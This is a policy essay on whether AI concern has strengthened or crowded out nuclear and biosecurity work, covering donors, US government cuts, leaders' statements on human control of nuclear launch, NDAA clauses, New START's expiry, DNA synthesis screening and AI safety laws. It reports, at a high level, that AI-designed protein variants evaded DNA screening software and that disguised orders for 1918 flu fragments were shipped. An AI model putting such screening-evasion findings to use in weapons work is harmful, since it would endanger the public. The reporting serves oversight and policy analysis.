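AI companies and their foundations are also contributing money, though little of it is clearly for biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation has promised at least $1 billion over a year across all its programmes (*Update on the People-First AI Fund*). Its first $100 million for the life sciences is for diseases such as Alzheimer's (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). Biosecurity is one of three parts of a separate programme on AI resilience. The Foundation intends that part to cover both natural outbreaks and those that AI makes possible, so the work would address AI risk and other biological risks together, but it has not said how much it will spend on it. OpenAI itself offers help in kind through a scheme, announced in May 2026, to help trusted developers build tools for pandemic preparedness (*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*).

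Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation and Anthropic committed $200 million to programmes that use Claude. Some programmes screen vaccine candidates, and others support health workers and farmers. The Gates Foundation's share is not new money if it would have gone to health anyway. Requiring projects to use Claude could also steer them away from better tools.

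In March 2025, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, because it thought companies might build it by 2030. It kept its older material on nuclear war and pandemics online. This is the clearest case of an organisation giving AI as its reason for doing less on other dangers. The effect of this change on biosecurity is unknown, since some of the young scientists it advises would otherwise have gone into vaccine work or nuclear policy, and some of those who choose AI will end up testing models for biological risks.

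### The government's cuts

The American government cut far more from preparing for disease outbreaks than foundations could replace, for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services moved to withdraw about $11 billion in COVID-era grants, mostly from state and local health departments, saying the pandemic was over. In May it cancelled $766 million in awards to Moderna, mainly for a bird flu vaccine, arguing that the vaccine's mRNA technology was under-tested. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said such vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections and that the money would go to other kinds of vaccine.

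The stated reasons for these cuts fit the political backlash after COVID-19 much better than crowding out by AI, even though the cuts came two years into the AI boom. The department did not move the money to AI. The August decision alone was worth more than seven times what Coefficient gave to biosecurity in 2025. The health department's decisions are therefore a likelier explanation than AI donors' choices for why the United States is less ready for a pandemic.

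### Comparing the totals

Nobody publishes a full total for AI safety funding, so Coefficient's commitments are only a minimum. *AI safety funder bulletin* adds smaller sums, including $100 million that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate in 2026 and $20–40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but some grants are not public and some donors also support other causes. Company research budgets and government institutes would raise the total. In 2025, Coefficient alone gave AI safety about 12 times Todd's estimate of annual private nuclear funding, and the ratio for 2026 could exceed 30. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a single $36 million grant to Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, which is more than Todd estimates the nuclear field receives from all private donors in a year.

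The size of this gap shows that nuclear work is poorly funded, but not where the AI money came from. Most of it comes from people who made their fortunes in technology and had never paid for arms control. Stan also reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A thousandth of that would more than double private nuclear funding. It would also make nuclear work dependent on the share prices of two AI companies, and the field has already lost one promised programme when a donor lost their fortune.

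The missing records matter most for nuclear work. An up-to-date count would need to separate private from government grants, spread multi-year awards over the years they cover, and mark which projects concern AI. Even that count would not show whether AI has drawn away expertise. Researchers would also have to trace the people who left nuclear and biosecurity organisations after 2020, record where each one went, and ask why. A list of job moves alone would not distinguish a specialist drawn away by AI from one who found work in AI safety after losing a nuclear job when MacArthur's grant ended.

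## What AI governance has produced on nuclear and biological threats

Donors can pay for research, but only governments can limit arsenals or make DNA suppliers check their customers. Since 2023, governments have adopted several measures that address AI together with nuclear or biological weapons. If concern about AI strengthens security against these older threats, some of the measures should be binding, outlast the leaders who signed them, and go beyond what governments would have adopted anyway.

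### Who decides on a launch

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called this the first such statement by the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

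Biden and Xi would have had no reason to make the statement without concern about AI, but it probably changed little in what either of them planned to do. AI Frontiers argues that they agreed so easily because neither would have considered letting a machine make nuclear decisions. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that Washington had pressed Beijing for months to drop its resistance to nuclear arms talks, and that official talks had resumed briefly and then stalled. AI gave the two governments a nuclear subject they could easily agree on when they could agree on little else.

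The statement is a nonbinding sentence in each government's summary of a meeting, and neither government appears to have withdrawn it. It does not provide the agreed definition of human control that Kimball says is missing.

Five weeks after Lima, Biden signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of those safeguards is the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section has no penalties and no reporting duty. It covers carrying out the decision but not the advice that leads up to it, and in the same section Congress welcomed AI in early-warning networks and planning. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised to keep a human in the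 loop for informing the decision as well as carrying it out.

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* is the best evidence that AI safety campaigners shaped a nuclear law. Encode, an AI advocacy group, writes that it helped develop the provision with both Armed Services committees, leading a coalition that included AI safety researchers, arms control experts and former defence officials. Encode may be exaggerating its own success, but it names the members of Congress involved. The provision mostly put existing executive policy into statute, which still matters because a president can rewrite a policy review alone but needs Congress to repeal a law.

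Two of the members of Congress Encode thanks, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, have sponsored a bill since 2016 to stop presidents from launching a nuclear first strike without Congress's approval. So some politicians who worry about AI also sponsor nuclear bills unrelated to it, but these two worried about nuclear weapons before AI. Their bill has never passed, though the much milder AI clause has.

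In 2023, Markey, Lieu and two colleagues proposed banning AI from launching nuclear weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a ban of this kind into its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the language, which prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft does not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, as a separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that month would have.

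The bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July, with Democrats objecting to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to add AI rules to the bill.

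A register of military AI incidents may be more useful than a launch ban, which forbids something no American official has proposed. The register would record errors like the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship. Both the Senate draft and the House bill would set one up, and the Senate's would include near misses. But the Pentagon office that would have to test AI systems under the Senate draft faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

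### Votes in New York

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against. The resolution is not binding, even on states that supported it. The six may have disliked its breadth, since it covers the whole command system and a government could keep the launch decision under human control without satisfying it.

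The text on AI in nuclear command did not win unusual support. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons got 150 votes in committee in October 2026, with 7 against. The comparison is rough because the two texts contain different demands. But if AI were persuading more governments to support disarmament, the AI text should have done at least as well as a resolution the Assembly has passed in some form for 33 years.

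American support for UN work on military AI has weakened. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that only Russia and North Korea voted against a general resolution on the subject in committee in 2024. A year later the United States voted against a follow-up text, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The change of administration is the obvious explanation.

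The Non-Proliferation Treaty matters far more than these resolutions because it is binding. Most countries have promised under it never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to negotiate disarmament. Its members review it about every five years, and the 2026 review ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press. The 2015 review failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 review failed when Russia objected to language about a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Both of those failures came before ChatGPT was released, so the 2026 failure can be explained without AI.

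Governments without nuclear weapons have been the most willing to address AI's role in nuclear weapons policy. In early December 2026, 75 states at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of the weapons and warned about AI in command systems, but all nine nuclear-armed countries stayed away, ETV Bharat reports. India, one of the nine, had told a UN debate in October that people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India also offered to make its policy of never using nuclear weapons first a legal commitment. India has had that policy for decades, and making it legally binding would reduce danger with or without AI.

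### Trump and Xi in 2026

Before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Kimball urged him and President Trump to open high-level talks on reducing nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapon systems. They partly did so. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither article mentions a commitment on nuclear launch.

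The incident channel exists because of concern about AI, and it could help in a nuclear crisis. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese military network, officials could use the channel to explain before Beijing mistook the intrusion for the start of an attack. This would work only if someone answered and Beijing believed the explanation. Work on military crisis communications would probably have gone ahead without the concern about AI, since the two armed forces had already resumed high-level contact before the Lima meeting.

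Xi and Trump still disagreed about controlling AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* reports that Xi wanted AI to always remain under human control, while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

In November they met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer than the Lima sentence, because a commander who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is still involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Lima promise had been put in writing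 two years earlier, when there was less alarm about AI.

### The treaty that expired

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. According to VTC News' *Nga*, a Vietnamese report from November 2025, Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year while the two countries negotiated a replacement, but at that point Trump had not formally answered and no negotiations had started.

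The treaty had been failing for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming American support for Ukraine. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China, whose arsenal is far smaller, insists that the other two make large cuts first. Russia and China also object to Golden Dome, the missile shield Trump plans to build.

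None of these disputes is about AI, but AI could still have played a less visible part. A government that expected AI to expose its submarines or improve an opponent's missile defences would have a reason to refuse a limit on warheads, which would compound nuclear risk. None of the three governments has given that as its main reason. AI could also divert attention from nuclear risk by taking up leaders' limited time. The September summit looks like an example because it produced an AI dialogue and no talks on arsenals, but Beijing was already refusing to negotiate in 2024, when AI took up far less of the agenda.

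On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for the first leader-level talks on nuclear arms control since the treaty expired. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three countries. El Nuevo Día's *Trump, Xi y Putin mantienen inusuales conversaciones sobre riesgos nucleares* (2026) reports that they talked for about 70 minutes and agreed mostly on UN reform, oil refining and restricting the International Criminal Court. The talks were short, but more time would not have removed the obstacle, which was that each side wanted the others to give something up first.

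Congress legislated on AI and the nuclear arsenal in the same act. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has gone through the annual defence bill, and the 2026 act devotes a title to AI and other emerging technologies. The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that the same act made permanent a yearly ban on deploying fewer than 400 land-based long-range missiles. It also brought forward the first deployment of a new nuclear cruise missile by two years, to 2032, and created a programme to develop new or modified weapons within five years instead of the usual ten to 15. The 1,259-page act was long enough to cover both subjects, so AI did not crowd out nuclear weapons, but lawmakers' interest in AI did not make them more cautious about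 the arsenal either.

### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening, which works whether or not a chatbot helped the buyer, is the best test in biology of whether work on AI risk also helps reduce older threats. It long predates concern about AI. Leading suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily, the American government issued guidance in 2010, and the health department proposed stricter guidance in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

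President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 cited AI as a reason to expect more misuse of synthetic DNA. It directed the White House science office to write a screening framework, and agencies that fund biological research to make compliance a condition of their grants. Under the framework, published in April 2024, researchers with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers who attested that they checked sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders and kept records. Suppliers would at first check stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and from October 2026 stretches of 50, which would make smaller fragments detectable. Officials already wanted better screening, but the order tied it to research money, which is the clearest biosecurity gain that concern about AI has produced.

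President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The framework survived, and its purchasing condition was due to begin on 26 April. On 5 May, Trump signed an order on dangerous biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. The framework's October 2026 date for checking shorter sequences has also passed, but Trump had ordered the framework revised or replaced 17 months earlier.

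The May order came out of anger about risky virus research and the origin of COVID-19, with AI in the background at most. The administration was hostile to Biden's AI policy but had its own reasons to want DNA screening. In July 2025 it put screening back into AI policy. Its AI Action Plan recommended that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that screen, that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' own attestations, and that suppliers share data so that a customer refused by one can't go to another. Agencies still had to turn these recommendations into rules.

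None of these versions affects someone who spends private money, because each is a condition on federal grants. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would have the Commerce Department write rules for all suppliers. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding screening duties in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law. The forecasters who expected safeguards to remove most of AI's added risk assumed mandatory screening, which American grant policy does not provide.

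Researchers at Microsoft achieved a more lasting improvement without any law. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, they and several screening companies used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of dangerous proteins and found that screening software missed many of them. The companies then updated their software, which on average caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The work would not have happened without concern about AI. The improvement helps mainly against redesigned sequences, and only at suppliers that screen.

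### Duties on AI companies

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require the largest AI developers to plan for catastrophic misuse.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with over 10^26 operations; main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
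| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

These laws exist because of concern about AI, and they bind companies. California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The European code of practice, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, also lists such weapons among the risks they must assess. Companies mostly have to publish a plan, follow it and report failures, so a company with a weak plan could comply.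 Thresholds based on computing power will also miss capable models as developers learn to train them with less. The state laws face a political threat because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI.

The laws do little about states' nuclear weapons. Their nuclear clauses concern private individuals asking a chatbot for help, and the EU AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military purposes. A defence ministry could therefore use an error-prone model in its warning centre without breaking the Act.

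The companies' biological safeguards are older than the laws. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because its tests could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that July. Both companies' protections included filters that check conversations for dangerous biological requests. These filters limit one route to an attack but do not improve vaccines or disease monitoring. The companies also decide whether to keep their safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. The state and European laws make it harder for a company to abandon its safeguards quietly, but they let it decide what most of those safeguards are.

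### AI testers and weapons scientists

Governments have also connected their new AI institutes with older security agencies. In November 2024 the American AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health to test models for dangerous knowledge. Companies take part in the testing voluntarily. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and kept biosecurity among its priorities, so the cooperation outlasted the executive order.

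The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, has worked with Anthropic since 2024. Much nuclear weapons knowledge is secret, so a company can't judge alone whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous, and the agency can't easily share that knowledge with it. In August 2025 they announced a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. If one conversation in 100,000 were worrying, a filter that was wrong 4% of the time would flag about 4,000 harmless conversations for every worrying one, so the filter is a way to choose which conversations a person should review.

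This cooperation uses nuclear and biological expertise to make AI safer. It is harder to find examples of AI governance reducing nuclear or biological risks, such as an AI institute paying for safer storage of nuclear material or better laboratory inspections. The cooperation could even divert a little effort from non-proliferation, if the weapons scientists would otherwise have worked on it. An agency that hired extra people for the testing would have diverted no one, and would have more specialists to call on in an emergency. Staffing records would show whether agencies hired extra people or reassigned existing staff.

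### What has no AI clause

Most of the surviving measures are about AI, while the largest gaps are in work that has little to do with it. There is no limit on American, Russian or Chinese warheads, no agreement to take missiles off high alert, and no inspection of the arsenals that New START used to cover.

No AI law makes up for the cuts to public health departments and vaccine projects. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, half a century after it took effect. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* records that in December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on strengthening the convention without a vote, which shows that the aim is uncontroversial when it requires nothing of states. Trump told the Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention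 using an AI verification system, though software can't verify a laboratory that inspectors may not enter. The United States had rejected a verification agreement in 2001, so his proposal is still the kind of opening hoped for by people who see work on AI and biological risks as complementary.

### How to recognise a gain

The launch ban, if Congress passes it, will be a rule about AI. A wider test is whether proposals without an AI element, such as lower alert levels or longer decision times, have succeeded more often since 2023 than before. If, in a hypothetical case, Congress passed two of 40 such proposals in the ten years before ChatGPT and two of 20 in the four years after it, the success rate would have doubled. But with so few successes, the change could easily be chance, and researchers would have to examine the hearings to tell whether it was. Markey and Lieu's first-strike bill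 is one such proposal to watch.

A shared definition of human control between governments would be better evidence than another affirmation of it, particularly if the definition covered the information leaders receive and the time they have to judge it. A successor to New START would also be evidence if the parties agreed to limits because they feared what AI might do to their forces. The three leaders announced nothing close to either in Shenzhen.

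DNA screening offers a more direct measure because researchers can test whether it works. In 2023 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. Researchers could repeat the test after any new rule takes effect. If half the suppliers then refused, the improvement would be far larger than chance could explain. To find out whether concern about AI caused the improvement, the researchers could ask the suppliers that had started refusing why they changed, and check the answers against the dates of the Microsoft software update, the grant conditions and any new law.
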